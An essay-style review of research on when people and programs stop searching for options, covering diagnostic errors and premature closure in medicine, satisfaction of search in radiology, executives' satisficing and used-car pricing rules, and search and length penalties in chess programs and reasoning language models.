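Doctors can make similar errors without stopping early. Anchoring means focusing too much on one feature of a case. A doctor who fixes on a patient's history of panic attacks may order every appropriate test and still explain away the results. Overconfidence means being surer than the evidence warrants, but doctors who stop early are not always overconfident. A doctor with a full waiting room may stop early while knowing she could be wrong. A doctor who has never heard of a disease lacks the knowledge to diagnose it, however long she thinks.

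These errors are hard to separate in practice. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* reports a review of 30 emergency cases, which found five or six biases in a typical case. The reviewers identified anchoring in 16 cases, premature closure in 10, "search satisficing" in 9 and overconfidence in 5. Anchoring usually came first or second in the sequence of errors, and premature closure around fourth. Fixing on one feature could plausibly lead a doctor to settle on a diagnosis too soon, but the reviewers already knew how each case had ended when they ordered its errors.

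### How doctors reach a diagnosis

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Arthur Elstein and his colleagues watched experienced doctors examine actors who played patients. Medical students traditionally learned to collect all the facts before considering what they meant, but these doctors thought of a few possible diagnoses within minutes and used their remaining questions and tests to choose between them. Doctors who reached the right diagnosis seemed to use the same method as those who missed it. A doctor could also do well on one case and badly on the next, which suggested that knowledge of the particular disease mattered more than general reasoning skill.

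According to Monteiro, Norman and Sherbino in *The 3 faces of clinical reasoning*, researchers now generally agree that doctors diagnose in two stages, first quickly thinking of one or more hypotheses and then testing them more slowly. Because most researchers consider the first stage impossible to observe, recent work has concentrated on improving the second.

A doctor seeing the patient with the cough might think of pneumonia, bronchitis and asthma. She can miss the right diagnosis by dropping it too early or by never thinking of it. If the clot isn't on her list, careful testing may show that none of the three fits and make her think again. But it may also turn up just enough support for pneumonia to satisfy her, leaving her in the same position as the commander who never thought of a rope.

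### A study of 100 errors

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a 2026 study, cites earlier estimates that diagnostic errors affect 5 to 13 per cent of outpatients and 5 to 23 per cent of inpatients.

The claim that premature closure is the leading cause comes largely from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), in which Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon examined 100 errors by internists, who specialize in adult medicine. They found the cases through voluntary reports, hospital quality reviews and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where possible, and listed every factor that seemed to have contributed.

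In seven cases they found no fault. In the other 93 they counted 548 factors, nearly six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases and system-related ones, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, to 65. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports that 28 per cent of the errors were cognitive and 19 per cent system-related. These percentages are consistent with the case counts if they cover only errors with one kind of cause, which leaves 46 cases with both.

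The most common cause of diagnostic error in Graber and colleagues' study was premature closure, which they defined as failing to continue considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Because each case had many contributing factors, the most common cause need not have been present in most cases, and it would seldom have acted alone. The researchers rarely blamed a lack of knowledge, and *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* puts its share in their study at about 3 per cent.

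### Judging with hindsight

The reviewers knew that every diagnosis in the collection was wrong. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017), 37 doctors read eight cases and looked for biases in the diagnosing doctors' reasoning. They could not agree on which biases were present, and they identified twice as many when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong.

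Collecting only errors also leaves out the cases in which the same stopping policy gave the right answer. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients with similar symptoms and always stops considering alternatives once she is 95 per cent sure of a diagnosis. If she judges her own certainty accurately, she will misdiagnose about 50 of them. A reviewer who examines only those cases will find that in each one she stopped when an alternative was correct. He will not see the roughly 950 patients she diagnosed correctly.

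To show that she stopped too soon, he would need to know what more investigation would have achieved for all 1,000 patients. Ten more minutes with each patient would take about 167 hours. If that caught half of the errors, she would spend nearly seven hours for each error caught. That would be well worthwhile if the errors were missed blood clots, but not if they were missed sprained ankles. Graber and colleagues' study shows that premature closure often accompanies errors, but it can't show how often doctors should have kept investigating.

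### Lack of time or lack of knowledge

In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues (2016) dispute the idea that faulty reasoning is the main cause of diagnostic errors, and give more weight to gaps in knowledge. They point out that much of the evidence on biases comes from undergraduates answering questions that require no expertise. Experimenters can induce some biases in doctors, but how much these contribute to errors in real diagnoses remains unclear.

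If the doctor with the coughing patient doesn't order a scan for a clot, a reviewer may write "premature closure" beside her decision. That label doesn't explain why she stopped there. Perhaps she didn't know that a clot could look like pneumonia.

*Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* gives some support to this view. Reviewers of 181 errors from malpractice claims blamed failures of judgement in 79 per cent and lack of knowledge in 48 per cent. The gap between that 48 per cent and the other study's 3 per cent is too large to come only from differences between the doctors. The two groups of reviewers probably meant different things by knowledge. The malpractice reviewers also knew how the litigation had ended, and their agreement on what counted as an error was only moderate.

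*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), which disputes Norman's conclusion, observes that doctors reason quickly, seldom write down the steps and may not be aware of them. This makes biases hard to detect in a written record, as defenders of the bias explanation say, but it makes missing knowledge equally hard to detect. Evidence from people who explain their reasoning as they go is more useful. *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* reports that people answering clinical test questions showed signs of bias on 59 per cent of items and of flawed understanding on 61 per cent, so at least a fifth of the items must have involved both.

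Doctors' own accounts of their errors provide similar evidence. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* used doctors' reflections on their misdiagnoses to help assign each one a single cause. Premature closure was again among the most common causes, but the researchers note that a lack of skill, for example in interpreting scans, may sometimes explain it. Norman and colleagues seem right that stopping early is often a symptom of another problem. This supports a version of the limits explanation in which doctors stop early mainly because they don't know what else to look for.

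### The second abnormality in an X-ray

Radiology allows a cleaner test because researchers can add an abnormality to an image and know it is there. In 1962, the radiologist William Tuddenham suggested that finding one abnormality satisfies the reader, who then stops looking and misses others. The phrase "satisfaction of search" comes from this idea, though nobody tested it for almost thirty years.

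Around 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues took chest X-rays that each contained a real abnormality and added a simulated nodule, a small round spot, to a copy of each. Radiologists were more likely to miss the real abnormality when the nodule was present. Because the two versions were otherwise identical, poor image quality could not explain the extra misses.

If Tuddenham was right, the radiologists should also have finished sooner once they had found the nodule. Berbaum's group timed them in 1991 and found that they spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. In 1998, the group tracked eye movements and found that radiologists looked at the real abnormality for as long with the nodule present as without it.

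Other eye-tracking studies suggest that readers often look straight at what they miss. Researchers distinguish between never looking at an abnormality, looking too briefly to recognize it, and looking long enough but deciding that it is harmless. In a 1995 study by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists looked at about 90 per cent of the abnormalities they missed. They spent less time on images with two abnormalities, as Tuddenham would have predicted, but they had only 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80 per cent of them.

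Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, reviewed three explanations. The first is Tuddenham's. The second is that a reader who has found one abnormality starts looking for others like it. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when both were of the same kind. The third is that the first finding takes up attention and memory that the reader needs for the second. People searching for letters on a screen missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared once found.

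Adamo and colleagues conclude that each explanation has some support but none accounts for all the errors. They propose that the reader keeps the first finding in mind as a template, which uses up attention and draws her eyes to similar things until the template fades. They acknowledge that this theory is largely untested. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats Tuddenham's idea as incorrect.

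### New evidence that people do stop early

Berbaum's timings may have hidden early stopping. Examining and reporting the first abnormality takes time, so a reader could cut the rest of her search short and still finish in the usual time. Berbaum's group found this pattern in 2013 with chest CT scans, which show the body in slices. When they added a nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on all the others.

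Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, designed an experiment that excluded reporting time. They hid faint faces, some easy to see and some hard, in photographs of forests and asked 60 members of the public to find them all. Each scene contained zero, one or two faces. People found a hard face 58 per cent of the time when it was the only one and 48 per cent of the time when the same scene also contained an easy one.

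When a scene had one hard face and people missed it, they searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up. When people found an easy face but missed a hard one, they searched for only 12.8 seconds in total. After finding an easy face, individuals kept looking for between 2.4 and 21.2 seconds, and those who looked longer found more of the hard faces.

Hollingworth and colleagues also ran a shorter version with 18 radiologists, who found 69 per cent of hard faces that were alone and 50 per cent of those that shared a scene with an easy face. The radiologists also stopped earlier after finding one face, although a programming error prevented the researchers from subtracting reporting time precisely. The sample was small, and looking for faces in a forest differs from looking for tumours, but the results are good evidence that Tuddenham's explanation accounts for some of the misses.

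It is weaker evidence that these people stopped too soon. Each member of the public saw 60 scenes, of which 36 contained an easy face, and 12 of those also contained a hard one. After someone found an easy face, the chance that another face remained was therefore about one in three. Of the other 24 scenes, 12 contained a hard face, so the chance was about one in two for someone who had found nothing, and it makes sense to search longer in that case. Participants also received a flat $8, so finishing early did not reduce their pay, and they took 18.6 seconds per scene when they could have averaged 30.

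Adamo and colleagues describe a related result in which people who expected a second target searched for longer. Experienced readers may learn from their work to expect few targets, because most of the images they see contain nothing serious. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which people found about 93 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 70 per cent when one image in a hundred did. If people stop when further searching no longer seems worth the effort, they should search less when there is less to find. Whether they reduce their search by the right amount depends on how much harm a miss does, and a laboratory participant loses nothing by missing a target.

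### When a second look is worth the time

Suppose a radiologist has found a broken rib and is deciding whether to look over the image again. Let *p* be the chance that she has missed something, *d* the chance that another look would find it, and *H* the harm if she never finds it. The look takes time worth *t*. It may also produce a false alarm, with chance *f* and cost *F*, when there is nothing to find. She should look again if

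*p* × *d* × *H* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a doctor has missed an abnormality, another look would find it half the time, and missing it would do $10,000 of harm. The expected benefit of looking again is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100. The look takes a minute of her time, which costs $5. It also raises a false alarm 3 per cent of the time, leading to a $500 scan, which adds about $15. She should look again, since the expected benefit is $100 and the expected cost is about $20.

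If the doctor finds nothing, the chance that something remains falls to about 1 per cent. If each further look is equally good at finding a remaining problem, the benefit of looking again roughly halves each time.

| Look | Chance that something remains | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2% | $100 | $20 |
| Third | 1% | $51 | $20 |
| Fourth | 0.5% | $25 | $20 |
| Fifth | 0.25% | $13 | $20 |

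On these figures, she should stop after the fourth look. In practice she should probably stop sooner, because she is likely not to recognize an abnormality that she has already overlooked twice. Having someone else look may then be more useful than looking a third time herself.

The answer depends on how much harm a miss would do. If she could have overlooked only a minor fracture, and missing it would do $1,000 of harm, even the second look would be worth just $10 and she should skip it. The answer also depends on the first finding. A patient who has broken one bone in a car crash is more likely to have broken another, so finding the first break is a reason to search harder. In that case, *p* might be 10 per cent and the second look worth $500.

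Her time may also be worth far more than $5 a minute. Suppose that if she takes the extra minute, another image will go unread. If that image has a 10 per cent chance of showing an equally serious abnormality, which she would spot 80 per cent of the time, reading it would be worth $800, so she should move on. A hospital that gives its radiologists too many images can make stopping early the right choice for each of them, and training them to read more carefully will then do little to reduce misses.

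### Getting doctors to think again

In *Diagnostic Reasoning*, Monteiro and Norman (2013) reviewed the evidence and concluded that neither making doctors slow down nor teaching students about biases has any effect on error rates. Norman and colleagues later reached the same conclusion about bias training, but found small, consistent benefits from helping doctors reorganize what they know. If extra thinking rarely changes the answer, a doctor loses little by stopping early, and teaching her more is the best way to make further thought worthwhile.

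Specific procedures seem to work better than general advice. In structured reflection, a doctor writes down the findings that support her diagnosis, those that contradict it and those she would expect but hasn't seen. She then does the same for each alternative. In 2010, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested this on 36 trainee doctors in the Netherlands. After seeing certain diseases, the second-year trainees tended to wrongly give the same diagnoses to patients with similar symptoms. They became more accurate when they worked through those patients' cases again using the procedure. The trainees already knew enough to get these cases right, which may be why reflection helped.

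Checklists could work by prompting a doctor to think again or by supplying diagnoses she hadn't thought of. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) proposed general checklists to make doctors pause and reflect, and specific ones to list diagnoses they must not miss. To help separate the two effects, Juliane Kämmer and colleagues (2021) gave 90 medical students simulated cases, some with a list of 17 possible diagnoses. Students with no list were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those whose list included the correct diagnosis. Those whose list left it out were right only 43 per cent of the time, even though they spent over a minute longer on each case. The content of the list mattered, and the extra time by itself did not help.

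Remedies in radiology have had mixed results. Adamo and colleagues report that software that marks suspicious areas made no difference to satisfaction of search in one study, and that injecting a dye to highlight abnormalities made it worse, perhaps because the bright areas drew attention from the rest. Radiologists missed fewer second abnormalities when they had to describe their search aloud, though Berbaum's group had them do this to find out why readers missed things, not as a remedy.

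### Advice from AI systems

A language model can list possible diagnoses for any patient, which makes it a natural extension of the checklist. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, predicts that AI will help most when it gives doctors relevant knowledge and helps them distinguish competing diagnoses without adding to their mental load. It also reports that none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

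Access to such a system is not enough if the doctor has already made up her mind. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have dismissed good suggestions because they had already settled on their own diagnoses, and others may have asked poor questions.

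If early commitment were the main obstacle, doctors should do better when they see the system's opinion before forming their own. A 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, led by Selin Everett, tested this with a system that showed where its diagnosis agreed with the clinician's and where it differed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the system gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75 per cent for those using ordinary reference sources. The 3-point difference between going first and going second could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who had already formed an opinion still made use of the system's, at least when it showed them where the two conflicted.

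A doctor who sees the system's answer first runs the opposite risk of stopping at the machine's diagnosis instead of her own. In another 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model and planted errors in half of the cases for one group. Doctors who received only sound advice scored about 85 per cent, and those who received some faulty advice about 73 per cent. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output, and could have ignored the advice. More accurate models would give bad advice less often, but doctors would then get less practice at catching it.

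## How executives search for options and when they stop

What makes executives start looking for options matters as much as what makes them stop, because they may not know they have a problem. A doctor learns of a problem when a patient comes in with a complaint, but the customers an executive could have won with a better product do not come in to tell him. A company can earn an ordinary profit for years while nobody looks for a better way to run it.

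### Search that starts with a missed target

Cyert and March call the search that follows a missed target *problemistic search*. A hotel manager who wants to fill 70 per cent of her rooms and fills only 60 might first cut weekday prices or list the hotel on another booking site. If that doesn't help, she will consider something further from her usual business, such as turning a floor into offices, before she lowers the target.

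Weitzman's Pandora would start with the option that has the highest reservation value, which might be the offices, but the hotel manager starts with the option closest to what she already does. Her approach is often sensible because familiar changes are easy to try and she can predict their effects. But if lower prices bring her back to 70 per cent, she will never consider the offices, even if they would have earned far more.

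A manager who weighed the costs and benefits of searching would also search harder after bad results, because they suggest that something better is available. Results just above and below a target should distinguish this manager from one who searches only after missing the target. If the target is to fill 70 per cent of rooms, managers who fill 69 and 71 per cent have almost the same reasons to look for improvements, so the target explains why only the manager at 69 per cent looks, if that is what happens.

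To test this, researchers need to know what the target was, but few studies measure it directly, according to Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph's *Aspiration Adaptation*. Most researchers estimate it from the past results of the company and its industry. In 2003, for example, Henrich Greve found that Japanese shipbuilders spent more on research when their returns fell below such an estimate. He tried different weightings of company and industry results and kept the one that best explained the data, which gave the industry 80 per cent of the weight. The finding is consistent with the theory, but choosing the target that best explains the data makes the test easier to pass.

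### Managers who state their own targets

A management game avoids this problem because the players can state their goals. Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, studied teams of MBA students and of managers on an executive course. Each team ran a simulated company that sold two consumer products, and set a sales goal each round.

Lant found that a simple rule, adjusting the last goal by how far the team had beaten or missed it, described the teams' goals better than economic theory, which assumes they would use everything they knew to forecast sales. The teams also tended to be optimistic. For instance, a team that sold 90,000 units against a goal of 100,000 might aim for 97,000 next time. This is not necessarily a mistake, since people sometimes set a goal they don't expect to reach to make themselves work harder. Lant also thought that adjusting goals this way could eventually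 lead teams to behave much as rational ones would.

Sinha and colleagues later had MBA students run a battery company in a game for up to eight simulated years. Students' goals responded separately to their own results and to the industry's, and missing a goal had a different effect from beating it. Cyert and March's original formula, which treats missing and beating a goal alike, fitted less well. Both games show how people choose goals, but neither comparison tested whether the goals were good.

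*Adaptive aspirations and performance heterogeneity* (Blettner and colleagues, 2015) followed German magazines from 1972 to 2010. Publishers focused more on their own targets early in a magazine's life, and again as the magazine or its parent company aged. Those who began to watch their competitors only when close to bankruptcy might have noticed the problem while they still had money to fix it if they had started earlier.

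The researchers used the number of copies printed as the target, and executives at a few companies confirmed that this was reasonable. The measure is still imperfect, since a publisher who expects to sell 100,000 copies may print 120,000 because running out would cost more than throwing some away. Changes in the print run can therefore reflect the price of paper as well as how many copies the publisher hopes to sell.

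### Pricing used cars

Managers set prices much more often than they choose strategies, so their pricing rules are easier to observe. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Adaptive Heuristic Pricing*, tracked two BMW models on Germany's largest used-car website for 15 months from December 2010. They published the full study in 2025 as *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*. To judge whether a price was high or low, they compared each car with others that matched it on 27 advertised features. Matching left 628 dealers and 16,356 cars.

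The table shows what the dealers did. A starting price of 0 per cent equals the price of the cheapest matching car on the market, and 100 per cent equals the price of the most expensive.

| What the dealer did | Share of dealers | Share of cars | Average starting price | Time before each cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the price at fixed intervals | 51% | 64% | 47% | 24 days |
| Cut the price at shortening intervals | 27% | 31% | 51% | 47 days, then 40, then 37 |
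| Never changed the price | 19% | 3% | 38% | |

Artinger and Gigerenzer conclude that 97 per cent of dealers use Simon's rule of starting with a high aspiration and lowering it. That figure includes dealers who never changed a price, who had only about four cars each in the sample. Some may have sold their cars before a cut was due, and others may not have had a rule for cutting at all. A safer estimate is that 78 per cent of dealers, who had 95 per cent of the cars, used the rule. Only about 12 per cent of dealers started at or near the lowest price, but the typical starting price was in the middle of the range, so "high" also needs qualifying.

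Interviews with 55 dealers gave similar results. Of these, 88 per cent said they considered changing a price only after a fixed period, but 70 per cent said they checked websites or market surveys before deciding how much to cut. Most dealers therefore used a simple rule to decide when to review a price, and current information to choose the new one.

For every additional dealer in the region, dealers waited about 3 per cent less time before cutting a price, though the effect was weaker in densely populated regions. At that rate, ten more competitors would shorten a wait of 33 days to about 24. Dealers in richer regions and official BMW partners waited longer. But the local market explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in waiting times, and adding the characteristics of the dealership and its cars raised this to about 8 per cent. Dealers may have had good reasons for the rest, such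 as how much space they had or what they paid to borrow, or they may just have picked a round number and kept to it.

Dealers also treated cheap and expensive cars alike. Average waits for the two BMW models were 27 and 29 days, and average price cuts were 3.5 and 3.3 per cent, although the larger model cost about twice as much. A pricing mistake on the larger car would cost more, so dealers who were rationing their time should have given it more attention. The similar figures suggest that dealers apply the same habit to every car.

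### The cheap twin

One of the researchers, shopping for a car at the world's largest dealership for used BMWs, found two virtually identical 20-month-old cars, one more than 10 per cent cheaper than the other. Artinger and Gigerenzer call this the "cheap twin paradox". It arises because, under the dealers' rule, the price depends on how long a car has been for sale. If one car arrives a month before its twin, it gets its first price cut while the twin is still at its starting price. In the sample, 14 per cent of cars had a twin at the same dealership on the same day at a different price.

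The rule explains small price gaps better than large ones. At the average cut of 3.4 per cent, a car's price takes four cuts to fall by more than 10 per cent. Four cuts take 96 days at the typical interval, but half the cars sold within 21 days. The researcher's twin cars had probably started at different prices, or differed in some way that the advertisements did not mention.

Twins are interesting because a maximizer could also start high and cut the price, as the economist Edward Lazear showed in 1986. Suppose that all buyers would pay the same amount for a car, that the dealer knows only that it is between 0 and €3,000 above his costs, and that he has two chances to sell. If he asks for €1,500 above cost both times, he will sell half the time and make €750 on average. If he instead starts at €2,000 above cost and the car doesn't sell, he learns that buyers would pay less than that and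 can drop to €1,000. He then has a one-in-three chance of selling at each price and makes €1,000 on average.

A dealer who tries to sell one car also learns what he can charge for an identical one. If nobody would pay €2,000 for the first, Lazear's dealer would not ask €2,000 for the second the next day. A dealer who starts every car high, regardless of how an identical one has just sold, ignores information he already has. Real buyers differ, however, and Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that only about one in ten insists on the cheapest matching car. A dealer who asks different prices for identical cars may therefore sell the cheaper one to a careful buyer and the other to a less careful one, whether or not he planned to.

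Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that the dealers' rule earned a profit of 18 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the strategy in the economic model that best fits the market as a whole, in which sellers vary their prices at random. This is one of the few studies of managers' rules that examines profit, but the comparison is weak. The researchers did not see the dealers' accounts, so they assumed that each car sold at its last advertised price and used an industry estimate of costs. They also acknowledge that the rule still needs to be compared with methods designed to help an individual seller adjust prices over time.

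The study therefore supports the environment explanation only in part. The dealers had little data to learn from, since a typical car had only two matches on the market and the number of cars for sale changed by more than 20 per cent within three months. Simple rules can do well with so little data, but this doesn't show that the dealers' rule beats a good analysis of the same data. The study's data are also from 2010 to 2012, so they cannot show whether dealers still cut prices on a fixed schedule now that they can buy pricing software.

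### Returns that are good enough

Executives who invest in buildings or factories often set a minimum return. Artinger and colleagues describe a study by Nathan Berg, who found that developers of office towers and shopping malls go ahead if they expect at least a certain percentage return within two or three years. For example, a developer who requires 20 per cent within three years will build a mall that she expects to return 22 per cent, without finding out whether offices on the same land would return 40. She also ignores returns after the third year, which matters much more if the building will earn steadily for decades than if nobody can forecast rents that far ahead.

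Requiring a minimum return does not by itself show that someone is satisficing, because standard finance theory also recommends a threshold. Under that theory, a company with enough capital should accept every project that returns more than its cost of capital, so the threshold moves with that cost.

John Graham and Campbell Harvey surveyed 392 chief financial officers for a 2001 paper. About three-quarters said they always or almost always calculated a project's net present value or rate of return, as textbooks advise. More than half also used the payback period, which is the time a project takes to earn back its cost. This measure leaves out anything the project earns after that.

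A better test is whether companies adjust the threshold enough when their cost of capital changes. In a study published in 2025, Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber used what executives told investors on conference calls to collect the returns their companies require. These required returns rose and fell with the cost of capital, but by much less than they should in theory. The gap between required returns and the cost of capital has grown over recent decades as capital has become cheaper. Suppose a company requires 15 per cent and its cost of capital falls from 10 to 7 per cent. If it keeps the old requirement, it will go on rejecting projects that return 12 per cent, although they now earn 5 percentage points more than the cost of capital.

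This looks like a costly habit, because the standard is too high. But it may make sense if a company has only enough good managers to run ten projects. The company should pick the best ten, and the return on the tenth sets the threshold, whatever the cost of capital. The cost explanation would then hold for the executives, with managers' time as the scarce resource. To decide between these readings, researchers would have to know which projects the companies turned down and whether they had people free to run them.

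People who screen new ventures use a different sort of threshold. Expert screeners at a Canadian service for inventors rated each venture on 37 characteristics, then weighed the good points against the bad. A tally based on their method forecast which early-stage ventures would succeed slightly better than a linear model did. The screeners looked at every characteristic and simplified only how they combined the ratings, so the result is evidence for simple judgement but doesn't show how many ventures a screener should look at before backing one.

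### One option or several

Kathleen Eisenhardt, a management researcher at Stanford, found in a 1989 study that executive teams that decided quickly considered more alternatives than slow teams did. She interviewed top managers about major decisions at eight companies that made small computers, an industry that was changing very fast. The fast teams took four months or less and the slow ones six months or more. Fast teams considered their alternatives at the same time. Slow teams tended to work on one and looked for another only when it fell through, which is how Simon described search. If executives stopped at the first option that met their standard, the fast teams should have considered the fewest.

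A company can sometimes save time by pursuing several options at once. Suppose it needs a partner, and negotiating with any candidate takes three months and succeeds half the time. If it approaches candidates one by one, it will need six months on average. If it negotiates with three at once, it has a seven-in-eight chance of finding a partner in the first three months, and needs about three and a half months on average. This takes more work, about 3.4 negotiations on average instead of two, but it can be the economical choice when delay is expensive. A fire commander can't do this because he has to think of his options himself, one after another, whereas a company can give each option to a different person.

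Eisenhardt also thought that comparing options made them easier to judge, and that a team with a second option was less likely to cling to a failing one. The fast companies tended to perform better. With only eight companies, though, it is hard to tell whether good decisions made them successful or whether capable managers were both quick and successful. In 1991, William Judge and Alex Miller studied 32 organizations in three industries. They too found that organizations that considered more alternatives at once decided faster, but speed was associated with better performance only in biotechnology, the fastest-changing of the three.

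Paul Nutt of Ohio State University spent decades studying organizations' decisions by interviewing the people who had made them. In a 1999 paper covering 356 decisions, he concluded that half had failed, and that limiting the search for alternatives was one of the main reasons. Chip and Dan Heath report in their 2013 book *Decisive* that only 29 per cent of the teams in one of his studies had considered more than one alternative. They also report that 52 per cent of decisions about whether to do a single thing failed in the long run, compared with 32 per cent of decisions with at least two alternatives.

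These figures are the strongest evidence that executives stop too soon, but they depend on what counts as failure. Nutt mainly asked whether the organization had put the decision into practice and was still using it two years later. By this measure, a hospital that builds the first extension its architect suggests has succeeded, even if another design would have cost half as much. A plan can also fail because staff resent a boss who imposed it, and such a boss probably didn't ask for alternatives either. Considering several options may help a decision survive because more people had a say in it.

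Executives probably gain more from comparing options than fire commanders do, because they have had little chance to learn from experience which first ideas are good. Every few weeks, a used-car dealer gets the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition requires. An executive who moves a factory may wait five years to find out whether it was a good idea, and by then so much else will have changed that he still may not know.

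### Companies that are missing from the evidence

Researchers usually study companies that still exist, which can make a risky way of deciding look good. Suppose 100 companies each buy the first rival that meets their standard. Half of them lose so much that they close, and the other half earn 20 per cent a year. Another 100 companies compare several rivals before buying one, and all of them survive and earn 12 per cent. A researcher who interviews the survivors will find that those that bought the first acceptable rival earn much more.

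Artinger and Gigerenzer suggest that good pricing rules survive competition much as well-adapted animals do, but their used-car study does not report whether dealers who priced differently were more likely to close, and 15 months is a short time in which to see this. Survival is also not a reliable sign of a good rule. Artinger and colleagues describe a simulated market in which some firms maximized expected profit, some satisficed and some learned by trial and error. Which firms survived depended heavily on the starting conditions, and maximizing was not consistently better. The magazine study offers better evidence on survival because it covers nearly four decades and includes publishers on the verge of bankruptcy, but it explains how publishers set their targets and does not show whether different targets would have saved them.

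Experiments that follow every company from the start avoid the problem. Arnaldo Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella and colleagues ran four such trials in Italy and Britain with 759 new businesses, and published the combined results in 2024. All the founders received business training, but the researchers taught a randomly chosen half to treat their idea as a hypothesis and decide in advance what evidence would count against it. These founders were more likely to abandon their idea. Those who carried on tended to change direction once or twice, instead of never or many times. The group taught this method also earned more.

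In Simon's terms, the training raised the standard an idea had to meet before a founder would stick with it, and founders did better as a result. They had evidently been able to search more carefully but hadn't done so, like the fire commanders who planned more after an hour's practice. This time the researchers also measured results, and counted the businesses that closed. But the founders were mostly beginners, and an executive with thirty years in one industry may already have learned to give up on a bad idea.

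## How AI systems decide when to stop searching

Training got founders to search more carefully, but researchers can run experiments on a computer program that they can't run on a founder. They can easily give the program ten times as much computing power and see whether it stops in the same place. They can also restart it from the same point hundreds of times, or make it continue after it would have stopped.

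### Chess and Go programs

Many strong chess programs use a neural network to suggest promising moves in a position and estimate who is winning. The program then runs searches, each of which follows one line of play a little further and updates the estimates. If it runs no searches, it plays the move the network rated most promising.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives one such program's ratings at different settings. It rated 1,658 with no search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, which take less than five seconds on a gaming graphics card. The first 10,000 searches added 1,456 points and the next 90,000 only 137. A 137-point lead is still useful, since a program with that lead scores about 69 per cent against the weaker version. But on average, each of the first 10,000 searches added about a hundred times as much as each later one. Search produced a similar gain in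 Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero rated 3,055 in 2017 when it played its network's first choice and 5,185 when it searched.

As expected, these results do not support the environment explanation. Chess and Go are intractable but not uncertain, so looking further ahead reveals more of what a move leads to. The programs usually stop because they have used their allotted time, which fits the cost explanation. Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source program, can also stop early without losing anything once no other move could overtake its current choice in the remaining searches.

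A program can also play chess well with almost no search. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on 15 billion moves that the program Stockfish had evaluated. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. That rating overstates its strength, because *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) rates it at only 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. Later networks have improved on it. The one in *Stop Regressing* (2024), which had a better training target, solved chess puzzles about as well as AlphaZero did with 400 searches.

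These networks still depend on search. Stockfish spent the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on the evaluations that Ruoss and colleagues used to train theirs. That search took place before the game, and the network reuses its results in every game. An expert's good first ideas may similarly come from her past analysis.

Good judgement can be worth more than extra search. According to *CHSM8* (2026), searching raised the rating of a program called ChessLFM from 1,687 to 2,001, but each move took about 30 times as long. In the same test, the networks of Ruoss and colleagues rated between 2,403 and 2,584 without searching. Judgement and search also work well together. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network that plays strongly without search, and versions of Leela that combined it with a full search won several elite tournaments against fields including Stockfish.

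If better first ideas leave less for search to add, a weaker network should gain more from the same extra search. The self-play program's developers also trained a much smaller network to imitate the full one, which allows a small test of this. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added 176 points to the small network's rating and 137 to the full network's. This fits the prediction, but the ratings are too imprecise to rule out chance.

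### How a language model learns to stop

Some language models, called reasoning models, write out their working before they answer. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the working ends when the model produces a special end token. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, including the end token, so it does not need an explicit standard for when its working is good enough.

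Training sets those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question many times, and the training process makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely, including stopping where it did. If only a right answer earns a reward, extra working is free and tends to grow. Many developers therefore subtract a penalty for length:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, 0 if not) − λ × thousands of tokens

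Here λ is the penalty the developer sets per thousand tokens. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 95 per cent of the time after 1,000 tokens and 96 per cent after 5,000. It answers a hard question correctly 20 per cent of the time after 1,000 tokens and 50 per cent after 5,000. If λ is 0.02, the penalty for the extra 4,000 tokens is 0.08, so training favours stopping early on the easy question and continuing on the hard one. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, and training favours stopping early on both.

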